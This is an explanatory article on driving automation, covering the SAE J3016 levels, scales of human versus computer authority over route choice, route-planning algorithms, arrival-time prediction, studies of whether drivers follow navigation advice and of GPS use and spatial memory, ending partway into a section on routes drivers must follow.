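# Levels of automation in driving: from manual driving to a car that plans and drives the whole trip

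## What driving consists of and how its automation is measured

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to perform part or all of the work of driving a motor vehicle on a sustained basis. It ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to vehicles that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers, lawmakers and journalists usually describe this range with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. It issued the first version of J3016 in January 2014, largely adopting a scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a level for full automation. The standard is voluntary, but Fernández Llorca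 (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, calls it a de facto standard because more and more legal frameworks apply it.

The six levels do not cover all the work of a car trip. Someone also has to decide whether to go, when to leave and which route to take. Navigation software proposes routes to private drivers, and delivery firms use software to prescribe routes to their couriers. Route choice and driving can each be automated without the other, so any account of automation in driving has to cover both who decides the route and who drives.

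### Three layers of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers, which J3016 builds on. Strategic decisions concern the trip as a whole: whether to travel, when, where to and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and what speed suits the road. Operational decisions are the moment-to-moment adjustments of steering, brake and accelerator, most of them made too fast for deliberation, that keep the car in its lane or away from a sudden obstacle.

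A driver going from home to an airport can choose from three roads. Motorway A takes 25 minutes and has a toll of 3 euros. Town road B takes 32 minutes and passes a friend's house. Country lane C takes 30 minutes and has no painted markings. The car has no driving automation, so the driver does everything.

The strategic work begins before the engine starts. The driver decides to go by car, works out a departure time from the check-in time, and compares the roads. Lane C is free and two minutes quicker than town road B, so a person who cared only about time and money would never take B. A costs 3 euros and saves five minutes over C, so choosing between them depends on whether the driver values time at more than 36 euros an hour. A reason to stop at the friend's house, such as returning a key, can change the choice. The driver may also reconsider the route on the way, for instance after hearing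 a radio report of a crash on the motorway before reaching the junction.

The choice of road largely determines the driver's tactical work. On the motorway the driver finds a gap at the end of the slip road, decides whether to pass a lorry, and moves over in time for the airport exit. In town the driver waits behind buses and stops for pedestrians. On a country lane with no centre line, the driver judges how much room to leave for an oncoming tractor and which of them should give way. The operational work is much the same on all three roads. The driver makes small steering corrections, eases off the accelerator, and brakes hard if a dog runs out.

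In practice, the driver's work on these layers overlaps. Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, describes driving as an ever-changing set of basic tasks that a person must integrate and interleave. A driver looking for the airport exit follows a strategic plan, prepares to change lanes and keeps the car straight within the same few seconds.

The driver also handles failures. If a tyre bursts on the motorway, the driver feels the car pull to one side, switches on the hazard lamps and steers onto the shoulder. J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

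### The dynamic driving task and the six levels

SAE International draws a line beneath the strategic layer and calls everything below it the dynamic driving task. The task comprises the real-time tactical and operational work of driving in traffic, which J3016 breaks into six parts:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
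- carrying out that response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A feature that needs visible lane lines, for example, might work on a motorway but be unavailable on a country lane without markings. The fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from doing its share of the driving task, or when the car leaves the operational design domain.

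| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles failures | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system; the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
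| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | Limited conditions |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

Automation counts towards a level only if it is sustained. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed without responding to the traffic ahead. Adaptive cruise control does respond to traffic and is the standard example of Level 1.

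At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed together, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so a supervising driver must watch the road and correct the system immediately when needed. From Level 3 upwards, what J3016 calls an automated driving system performs the whole dynamic driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a fallback-ready user, who may stop watching the road but must take over on a request to intervene. SAE International expects the system to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after that request.

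At Level 4 the system performs the fallback and can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help. It may still prompt somebody to drive, but only to reach the destination. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language online guide to the standard, contrasts this with Level 3, where the user may need to drive to maintain safety. If the person in the driver's seat has fallen asleep when motorway A ends, a Level 4 motorway feature will stop the car somewhere suitable, and the person will miss their flight. A Level 3 feature may also manage this if there is a clear shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee it.

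A Level 5 car is not limited to an operational design domain, except in conditions that a human driver could not handle either. SAE International does not expect it to drive in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice. In such conditions, the car would pull over and wait.

### What a level does and does not tell

A level describes a feature while it is in use. Fernández Llorca lists the belief that levels describe whole vehicles as a common misconception. On the airport trip, the same car could leave home at Level 0, run adaptive cruise control on the approach road at Level 1, add steering on the motorway at Level 2, switch to a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam and end in the airport garage with Level 4 automated parking. The exception is a vehicle built solely for driverless operation, where the feature's level is also the vehicle's.

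Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed a feature to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level from outside. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, and a Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. Roles are also defined by what is expected, so a fallback-ready user who improperly falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user in J3016's terms. These roles are technical and do not determine legal responsibility. Because a level records design intent, it is poor evidence of how well a car drives. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level, together with the operational design domain, as a promise that the developer makes to the public. That seems the right way to read it, and other evidence is needed to check whether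 the developer has kept the promise.

The level numbers are also nominal rather than ordinal. They label the levels without ranking them, like bus route numbers. SAE International denies that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or that it will arrive later, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It gives the example of an airport shuttle that runs on a fixed, enclosed course. Such shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep out anything unexpected. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer.

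Each row of the table down to Level 4 moves another piece of work from the person to the machine, and SAE International describes the levels as a step-wise progression. But it rejects the inference that a higher level means a better or more advanced product. It also acknowledges that, for simplicity, the levels combine two independent things, the division of roles and the conditions of use, into one series. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 through 4 has to state both.

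J3016 does not say that a fully automated vehicle must also be able to operate at all the lower levels. A driverless shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, for example, has no Level 2 mode. Even careful writers easily assume otherwise, as Fernández Llorca does in his diagram of the terminology. Whether levels are a good way to think about automation is disputed, but the table is precise about who is supposed to do what.

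### Where the standard leaves the route

The table omits route choice, which SAE International deliberately excludes from the driving task. Its definition of the dynamic driving task leaves out trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints. A later discussion also excludes decisions about "whether, when, and where to go, as well as how to get there", and a passage on Michon's layers classes choosing the best route as strategic. SAE International's reason is that the user makes these decisions, even when navigation software does part of the work. Switching on a navigation programme therefore doesn't change a car's level. A driver who follows spoken directions to the airport is at Level 0, and so is a courier whose employer prescribes every turn.

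Driverless fleets fit less well with the idea that the user makes the strategic decisions. For ride-hailing and delivery services, SAE International accepts that software may time trips, plan routes and even select destinations, in line with purposes that "the user" has defined. J3016 applies the term "user" to drivers, passengers, fallback-ready users, remote assistants and dispatchers, but in this passage it means the dispatcher or the company that sends the vehicles out, not the passenger. Strategic decisions can therefore count as "user-determined" even when the passenger chooses only the destination. Elsewhere, the standard lists route selection among a fleet's own operations, in the same item as payment.

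Its examples include a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a corporate campus on a route set by the dispatcher. A delivery vehicle in a business district must stay on roads its dispatcher specifies, but does not necessarily follow set routes. The owner of a Level 5 car sends it empty to an airport to pick up the family. In all these cases an automated driving system does all the driving, and its level does not depend on who chose the route.

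J3016 also distinguishes strategy from driving in the work of people who help driverless cars remotely. A remote assistant may give a stranded vehicle a new path around roadworks or confirm that the object in its lane is an empty bag. Choosing a destination or departure time counts as dispatch rather than remote assistance, even if the same employee does both jobs.

Fernández Llorca discusses a remark, from around 2012, that a truly autonomous car would answer the command "Take me to work" by driving to the beach. He replies that the user will always determine strategic tasks, so a fully automated car will never decide against the user's commands. This is a sound reading of J3016, but it leaves open whose commands count in a fleet. If an operator has instructed its software to avoid tolls, the car obeys the operator as its user and may take lane C, even if the passenger would gladly have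 paid 3 euros for motorway A.

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" to describe the roles of people and systems. The word has different technical, legal and everyday meanings, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority over the car. A passenger at Level 4 has no part in operating the car but may still have chosen where it goes, so it is clearer to ask which decisions she makes.

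### A scale for who decides

Describing authority over the route requires a different scale, and a suitable one predates J3016. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, particularly their sensors and mechanical arms. An operator at the surface could guide every movement by hand or leave some of the work to a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank set out ten degrees of delegation. The scale has circulated in several versions. The left and middle columns below paraphrase a later wording now in common use, and the right column applies it to the airport trip.

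| Point | What the computer does | Choosing the road to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The driver chooses from memory |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The screen lists A, B and C |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists A and C |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes A |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Guidance changes to C once the driver accepts |
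| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Guidance changes to C unless the driver declines in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Guidance changes to C and a voice announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The reason for C appears only in a menu |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The driver may never learn that A was an option |
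| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The software sets the route and accepts no input |

A route is advisory if a computer proposes it and the driver may reject or leave it at any time. Advisory routes lie between points 2 and 5, depending on how many roads the software shows and whether it waits for consent. Automatic rerouting that the driver can veto is point 6. A driver who doesn't respond to a proposed change, perhaps because they are busy with a roundabout, keeps the old route at point 5 but gets the new one at point 6. A binding route, which the driver must follow, belongs at point 7 or above when a computer sets it.

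The scale is complicated to apply to driving because it combines deciding with acting. Underwater, a computer that "acts" moves the arm. In a car that a person drives, navigation software can act only by changing the instructions on a screen. A programme may switch to lane C without asking, which is point 7, but the driver can ignore it and stay on the motorway. A route becomes binding for a human driver through a rule from outside the software, such as an employer's instruction or an order from a public authority. The upper points of the scale are therefore necessary for a computer to set a binding route, but they are not sufficient, at least while a person is driving.

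### Four stages, each with its own degree

Sheridan returned to the problem two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four kinds of function that the ten-point scale combines: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree.

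When navigation software offers an advisory route to the airport, it gathers the traffic reports and computes the travel times with no human help. It only suggests a route, though, and the driver decides whether to follow it and operates the car. If the route becomes binding, only the deciding changes, because the driver still operates the car but no longer chooses the route. This description is more exact than "more automated" because it identifies which part of the task changed.

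The same four stages also apply to the driving itself. In a car at Level 2, cameras and other sensors gather information, software analyses it, and the system steers and brakes. The supervising driver gathers and analyses much of the same information to catch the system's mistakes. The driver therefore steers less but has the new task of monitoring the system. This supports the claim by Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it, and can place new demands for coordination on the person.

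"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" proposes judging any design first by its effects on human performance, and then by criteria that include its reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are. A poor choice between the motorway and the lane usually adds a few minutes, and the driver can often correct it at the next junction, whereas a poor steering decision at motorway speed may leave no time for correction. A designer could therefore reasonably automate route choice on evidence that would be far too weak to justify automating steering.

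### Two scales that move independently

A person can do all the driving with little authority over the route, or do none of it and still choose the route, so the position on one scale cannot be inferred from the position on the other. The courier with a prescribed route is at Level 0, with the route decision at point 7 or above. The passenger who tells a Level 4 car to take town road B, because she wants to stop at the friend's house, has handed over all of the driving but kept the strategic decision. The scales still affect each other through the operational design domain. Choosing lane C may rule out a feature that needs painted lines, and a passenger who wants that feature may have to take the motorway.

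Automation therefore does not follow a single line of progress from the manual trip to the car that plans and drives everything. An advisory route, a binding route, supervised driving, driving with a person in reserve and the fully automated trip are convenient to explain in this order, because each step changes only one or a few parts of the arrangement. The historical order was different, since driverless shuttles were already carrying passengers around airports decades ago, on fixed courses that left no route to choose.

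## Route suggestions that the driver may override

Navigation software on a phone or dashboard screen suggests a route, estimates the arrival time and announces the turns. The driver can override it simply by taking a different road. Whether that is wise depends on which factors the software used to choose the route and which it left out.

### Searching the road network

Route-planning software treats the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, call the points vertices and the arrows arcs. A vertex can stand for a junction, and an arc for a stretch of road in one direction of travel. Each arc has a number called its weight, which may not be negative, and the software looks for the route whose arcs have the lowest total weight.

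If the cost is to cover both time and money, the software has to express them in the same unit. One simple way is to convert tolls into minutes:

cost in minutes = travel time + toll ÷ value of one minute

The airport trip shows how much depends on the last term.

| Road | Travel time | Toll | Cost at 0.30 euro a minute | Cost at 1 euro a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway A | 25 minutes | 3 euros | 35 | 28 |
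| Town road B | 32 minutes | None | 32 | 32 |
| Country lane C | 30 minutes | None | 30 | 30 |

With the same roads and traffic, the best route can depend on how much the driver values time. At 0.30 euro a minute, the toll counts as 10 extra minutes, and lane C is the best choice. At 1 euro a minute, the toll counts as only 3 extra minutes, and motorway A is the best choice, with a total of 28 minutes including the toll.

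Navigation applications rarely prompt drivers to enter how much money a minute is worth to them. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, note that most applications look for the fastest route unless the user changes the settings. That default ignores the toll, so it selects A. An option to avoid tolls rules out A, however much time the motorway would save.

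A person can compare three roads by hand, but a real network has too many possible routes to list, so software needs a method that finds the route with the lowest combined time and toll without trying them all. The standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm, named after the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Suppose the airport map has five places. From home it takes 5 minutes to the motorway junction, 12 to the friend's house and 14 to a village on the lane. The rest of the drive to the airport takes 20 minutes plus the toll by motorway from the junction, 20 by the town road from the friend's house and 16 by the lane from the village. If a minute is valued at 0.30 euro, the toll is equivalent to 10 minutes, so the motorway stretch counts as 30.

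The algorithm keeps a list of places and the shortest route it has found to each. At every step it takes the place with the shortest route off the list, treats that route as final, and checks the roads leading out of that place. If one of these roads gives a shorter route to another place, the new route replaces the old one.

| Step | Place taken off the list | Costs still on the list |
|---|---|---|
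| 1 | Home, 0 | Junction 5, friend's house 12, village 14 |
| 2 | Junction, 5 | Friend's house 12, village 14, airport 35 |
| 3 | Friend's house, 12 | Village 14, airport 32 |
| 4 | Village, 14 | Airport 30 |
| 5 | Airport, 30 | None; the search ends |

The search reaches the airport at step 2 but cannot stop there, because places with lower costs remain on the list and might lead to a lower-cost route, as two of them do. Once the airport has the lowest cost on the list, its cost of 30 is final, because any other route would have to pass through a place that already costs at least 30 and no road has a negative cost. The algorithm also records which place each cost came from, so the software can trace the route back from the airport through the village to home.

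Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in all directions, so a search for the airport also covers roads that lead away from it. Bast and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this waste. A second search can run backwards from the destination until the two searches meet, which roughly halves the number of junctions visited. The A* algorithm adds to the distance or travel time to each place a lower bound on what remains, so it examines places nearer the destination sooner. For travel time, an obvious bound is the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed on the network, but Bast and colleagues report that it makes the search little or no faster.

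Landmarks give better bounds. The software picks a few places as landmarks and computes the travel times between them and everywhere else in advance. If a crossroads is 50 minutes from a landmark and the airport is 20 minutes from the same landmark, then the crossroads must be at least 30 minutes from the airport. Otherwise a driver could get from the crossroads to the landmark by way of the airport in under 50 minutes.

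Software can also prepare the map itself. *Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks* (2012) explains contraction hierarchies, a technique that ranks junctions by importance, removes them in turn and adds shortcuts to preserve the shortest paths that ran through them. On the airport map, the village has only two neighbours, so a single shortcut of 30 can replace the stretches of 14 and 16. If the best route contains the shortcut, the software replaces it with the two real stretches before giving directions.

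The software calculates a shortcut's cost from the road costs on the day it creates the shortcut, so the figure of 30 becomes wrong if traffic slows the lane. Customizable Route Planning separates the preparation that depends on the road layout from the part that depends on costs, so it can take in new costs quickly. It can also assign costs to turns, such as a slow turn across oncoming traffic. By 2015, according to Bast and colleagues, software could find routes across a continent in milliseconds, and some algorithms could take in current traffic in under a second on an ordinary server. The leading methods were also provably exact, so if such software proposes a foolish route, the fault should lie in the map or the costs rather than the search.

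### Predicting the traffic ahead

To work out how long each road will take to drive, navigation applications estimate current speeds from the movements of their users' phones. One of them, Waze, also collects drivers' reports of crashes and closures. Current speeds are not enough, because a driver who leaves home now will reach the end of the motorway about 25 minutes later, when the rush hour may have started.

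*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts how long a route proposed by another system will take. The model joins about 20 road segments, which average 50 to 100 metres in length, into a "supersegment" that follows a common path of traffic. For each supersegment, it predicts the travel time of a car that enters now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.

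The model is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected road segments and learns from past journeys how conditions on one segment affect travel on others. Its inputs include live speeds from the last 34 minutes, in two-minute windows, and typical speeds for the time and day of the week of the request, averaged over the previous 17 weeks. The typical speeds also cover almost an hour after the request, so the model has information about a rush hour that has not begun.

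The system then works along the route one supersegment at a time. Suppose the driver will reach a supersegment after 15 minutes, and the model predicts a crossing time of 2 minutes for a car that enters after 10 minutes and 3 minutes for one that enters after 20. The system takes the value in between, 2.5 minutes, so the driver reaches the next supersegment after 17.5 minutes. The system uses that arrival time to choose which predictions to apply to the next supersegment.

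*DuETA* (2022), a paper on arrival-time prediction at the Chinese mapping service Baidu Maps, defines a route's travel time as the sum of the times on its road segments, usually hundreds of them. That holds for any completed trip, but Derrow-Pinion and colleagues warn that adding up many separate predictions can also add up their errors, so their system makes one estimate for each supersegment.

Google Maps previously used a simpler statistical model for each segment. The new model reduced the number of large arrival-time errors, meaning those above a set threshold, by more than 40 per cent in cities such as Sydney, according to its developers. This figure measures the accuracy of arrival times and does not by itself prove that drivers received better routes.

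After a missed turn, the software runs the same search from the car's new position. Suppose the driver reaches the village after 14 minutes, misses the turn and carries on for 2 minutes. Going back to the turn and taking the lane would take 18 minutes, 2 to return and 16 along the lane. A road ahead joins the town road and reaches the airport in 17, so the software suggests continuing. The 16 minutes already spent are the same either way and don't affect the choice. The driver will arrive after 33 minutes instead of 30.

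### What the cost leaves out

On the day of the flight, the software proposes lane C, but the driver takes town road B to collect the friend, who needs a lift to the airport. The software had no information about the friend and would not have chosen B at any value of time. The driver's choice is still sensible, because collecting the friend is worth more than two minutes.

A deliberate override and a missed turn look the same in the car's position data, so the software may keep directing the driver back to the lane. The driver can prevent this by entering the friend's house as a stop. The software then searches for the best way from home to the friend's house and from there to the airport. It returns B, which takes 12 + 20 = 32 minutes plus any wait for the friend.

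Samson and Sumi's participants had many such reasons. They chose roads that passed a petrol station or a restaurant, or dropped passengers off on the way to work. Some wanted to know about flooding, or about Philippine rules that keep certain cars off the road at certain hours. One driver in Japan looked for roads that were less slippery in winter, and he refused a narrow shortcut in the dark because he might not see a pedestrian in time. Software could include some of these considerations when it compares routes, for instance by adding penalty minutes for a narrow road, but the right number differs between drivers.

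Speed may not be the main consideration when people have time to choose a route. Samson and Sumi cite a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues in which respondents chose a route home from work on a prototype screen. Of the respondents, 49.1 per cent picked the fuel-saving route and only 18.4 per cent the fastest, although they had named speed as the factor they considered most. A choice on a survey screen has no consequences, so these shares may not carry over to real trips.

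### What happens if the driver does nothing

Navigation software designs differ in who has to act when the software presents a route, but the driver may override the route in all of them.

| Design | On the airport trip | If the driver does nothing | How the driver gets another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list to choose from | The screen shows A, B and C with times and tolls | Guidance does not start | Selects it from the list |
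| One recommended route | The screen shows C and keeps A and B in a menu | Guidance follows C | Opens the menu or drives another way |
| A reroute unless refused | During the trip, a notice announces a change from B to C | Guidance changes to C | Refuses in time or ignores the new directions |

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale, these designs correspond to points 2, 4 and 6. With the list, the driver has to compare the roads, which takes time but shows how many minutes paying the toll would save. With a single recommendation, a driver in a hurry may never see that comparison. At the time of Samson and Sumi's study, Waze went further by starting turn-by-turn guidance at once, so users had to look for alternatives themselves.

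The default affects how often the route changes, even when the driver's right to override stays the same. Suppose the software finds a faster route ten times in a month. The driver, who is busy with traffic, sees six of the ten notices in time to respond and wants three of those six changes. The route changes three times if each change requires consent, but seven times if each change takes effect unless the driver refuses it, because the four changes the driver missed also go through.

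Some of those four changes may be welcome. When a crash has closed the motorway, almost every driver wants the detour, and a driver who cannot safely look at the screen benefits from getting it automatically. The same default is a nuisance to the driver on town road B, who is there because of a friend the software does not know about. When the road ahead is closed, a designer could reasonably let a reroute take effect unless the driver refuses it, but ask for consent when the reroute would save two minutes.

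Settings work as defaults too. One of Samson and Sumi's participants had left Waze's option to avoid tolls switched off, and the app directed him to a toll expressway before rush hour, when the roads were still clear. He took a smaller road beside it instead. He could have ruled out the toll before leaving, but with the option off he had to override the route while driving.

There is some experimental evidence that people look for alternatives less when a tool shows them a route. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior* compared a tool that displayed a route to the goal with a paper map that did not. Users of the tool simply followed the route and were poor at recognising the scenes afterwards. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a default, because the paper map recommended no route, but the result fits the concern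 that suggesting a route discourages planning.

### How often drivers follow the advice

Fujino and colleagues, whose work Samson and Sumi summarise, analysed four years of satellite traces of journeys in a small area of Kyoto. They found that drivers often left the optimal route at badly signed junctions and near tourist sights. The traces did not show which route the drivers had intended to take or whether they were following guidance, so it is unclear whether they disobeyed any advice.

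Samson and Sumi recruited 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, who already used navigation software. Dashboard cameras filmed the road and the people in the car, and participants recorded their phone screens. The researchers then traced the recommended and actual routes, marked every deviation and interviewed the drivers about video clips of those moments.

The drivers started on the recommended route in 37 of 65 trips (56.9 per cent) and on their own regular route in the other 28. The published percentages imply that they started on the recommended route in 22 of 34 occasional trips but in only 15 of 31 commutes, where they knew the roads. They considered familiarity more often than any other factor. A fast arrival time was a reason for accepting the advice in only about a fifth of the trips that began on the recommended route.

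Across all the trips, Samson and Sumi counted 153 deviations, and only 12 trips had none. This total overstates how much drivers disagreed with the software, because in 25 trips the driver deviated just once, near the start or the end. Many of these deviations came from leaving a parking space or looking for one.

The interviews give a clearer picture of why drivers rejected advice:

- **Size of the saving.** One driver said he would take a new route if it was at least 10 minutes faster, but would keep to a familiar one if the saving was 2 to 5 minutes. He would hardly change from town road B to lane C for two minutes.
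- **Past errors.** Another driver avoided a particular small street because Waze had sent him there many times and he had got stuck.
- **Conditions on the road.** Drivers ignored a detour when the main road was moving better than the screen indicated. Some met closed roads or gated estates that were missing from the map, an error of a kind that can end in a lawsuit if somebody is hurt.
- **Independence.** One woman deliberately ignored the advice on some trips, because she felt "incapacitated" whenever she could not use the application.

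Two participants said that when they were late for something important, they took the fastest recommended route even if they didn't know the roads.

Samson and Sumi also sorted the reasons into overlapping categories, but these are less informative. "Practicality and sensibility" covered 94 per cent of deviations, so the category is too broad to explain much. Previous experience covered just over 1 per cent, even though in the interviews unfamiliar roads and bad memories were common reasons for leaving a route.

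Trips with deviations took 3.1 minutes longer on average than the software's estimate for the recommended route. The difference was only 0.13 minutes for trips with a single deviation, but 14.6 minutes for the eight trips with the most deviations. The deviations did not necessarily cause these delays, since a blocked road or a full car park can both slow a trip and make the driver deviate. Drivers who follow every suggestion may also take longer than predicted, because a fast road can become congested if they all use it.

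The study had only 17 participants, recruited by word of mouth and through social networks, so the figure of 56.9 per cent describes this group and not drivers in general. Several participants left Waze on for traffic news while taking their usual road to work, which shows that people can keep guidance running without obeying it.

### Navigation aids and knowledge of the area

A driver can override a route sensibly only if they know another road, or at least notice that the proposed one is odd. Regular use of navigation aids might weaken that knowledge. Experiments can test whether an aid reduces what people learn on a particular journey. It is harder to test whether years of use damage a person's general ability to navigate, and most of the evidence on this is correlational.

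Toru Ishikawa and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2008, with 66 people on foot. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that 22 of them used a phone with satellite positioning (GPS), 23 used a paper map, and the other 21 first walked the routes with a researcher. Each person had to find six places, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. The GPS users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and drew poorer sketch maps afterwards. The people the researcher had guided did best.

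The groups in the experiment did the same task, so the aid probably explains the difference between them. But the aid was a 2008 phone, and Ishikawa and colleagues suggested that users were unfamiliar with the technology, that the small screen could not always show both the person and the destination, and that the constantly changing display drew people's eyes away from the street. Larger screens and spoken directions may have since reduced these problems. The experiment also did not test drivers or long-term effects.

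Later experiments have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies, including six experiments that tested what people knew of an area after using GPS or another method. GPS users did worse in two of the six, did better on at least one measure in another two, and showed no difference in the remaining two. They also did better in six of nine experiments on wayfinding, which means finding and following a route. However, eight of those nine tested people while they were using the aid, so they show that guidance helps people reach places but provide little evidence of how well people manage without it afterwards.

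*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the most cited evidence on long-term effects. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. One test was a virtual maze with twelve paths, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. A person who had learned that the object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids went wrong. The first strategy depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

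Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on the first trial after the rearrangement (r = −0.22). In a second maze they noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26) and drew poorer maps (r = −0.22). A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Lifetime use was significantly related to 5 of the 11 measures, but Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant.

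Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial after the rearrangement (r = −0.68) and in drawing maps (r = −0.52). GPS use showed no such relation to decline on the first trial or on the two trials combined. With so few people, the estimates are very imprecise, and the interval for the larger correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10.

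These correlations could also arise because people who navigate badly use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue instead that GPS use caused the decline and that heavy users were not compensating for a weakness, because hours of use were unrelated to how participants rated their own sense of direction (r = 0.07). But these ratings did not predict performance in the second maze, and in the first maze people with higher ratings did worse after the rearrangement. The ratings therefore track ability too poorly to rule out differences in ability. In the follow-up, the interval for the relation between GPS use and change in self-rating runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so it is compatible with almost any relation. The study is consistent with harm from GPS use but does not establish it.

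Miola and colleagues combined 18 studies and found small negative correlations between GPS use and both knowledge of an area (r = −0.18) and self-rated sense of direction (r = −0.25). The estimate for wayfinding (0.07) was not significant. These averages mix experiments with correlational studies. For knowledge of an area, the correlational studies consistently found a negative relationship, while the experiments had mixed results. Miola and colleagues rated more than two thirds of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

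They searched the literature in December 2022, before the strongest contrary finding was published. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested 817 people in the United States with Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of goals. They measured reliance on GPS with Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire, minus one question. People who relied more on GPS did not travel significantly further to reach the goals (β = −0.03, p = 0.35), and the estimate was slightly in the direction of better performance.

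The researchers calculated that their sample was large enough to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. The game did pick up other differences, since people who played more video games took shorter routes. Still, Yavuz and colleagues also measured people at only one point in time, so their result cannot prove that GPS is harmless. Steering from a map studied a moment earlier also differs from remembering a place learned by exploring it. A convincing test of causation would randomly assign drivers to use or avoid navigation aids for months and measure their skills before and after.

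Research on older drivers gives another reason for caution about cause and effect. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that those who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of spatial navigation. The study suggests that confidence, more than ability, may determine who uses GPS, and that these drivers may have formed their skills before the technology became common. According to Scimex's summary of the research, *GPS technology is helping older adults to be more adventurous on the road*, people with poor wayfinding abilities who used GPS reported greater driving mobility than those who did not. Without a suggested route, some of them might stay at home, although this too is a correlation.

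The design of a navigation aid may matter as much as how many hours people use it. *Get the unbalance right*, a paper on handing mental work over to tools, cites evidence that aids which help users learn the layout of an area can improve navigation while preserving spatial knowledge. Two of Samson and Sumi's drivers had worked out a similar approach themselves. They looked up landmarks on Google Maps before a long trip, then kept the application running as they drove but listened to its directions only in unfamiliar areas.

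## Routes that the driver must follow

Samson and Sumi's drivers could leave a recommended route whenever they liked, without having to explain why. A parcel courier who changes the planned order of stops may have to explain the change to a supervisor, and a lorry driver who enters a restricted street may be fined. Both still do all the steering and braking, but an employer or a public authority has decided some or all of the route and can penalise them for leaving it.

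### Where the obligation comes from

The table shows where the obligation to follow a route typically comes from. The details vary between firms and countries.

| Source of the obligation | Who sets the route | How a deviation comes to light | What it can cost the driver | Common exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's dispatch software | The firm's planners and their software | Satellite positions, delivery scans, customers' complaints | A reprimand, lower pay or fewer orders | Blocked roads, a dispatcher's consent |
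| A legal restriction on hazardous loads, heavy lorries or a closed street | A legislature or road authority | Police checks, cameras, a crash | A fine, or the loss of a professional licence | Deliveries to addresses on the road, emergency vehicles, special permits |
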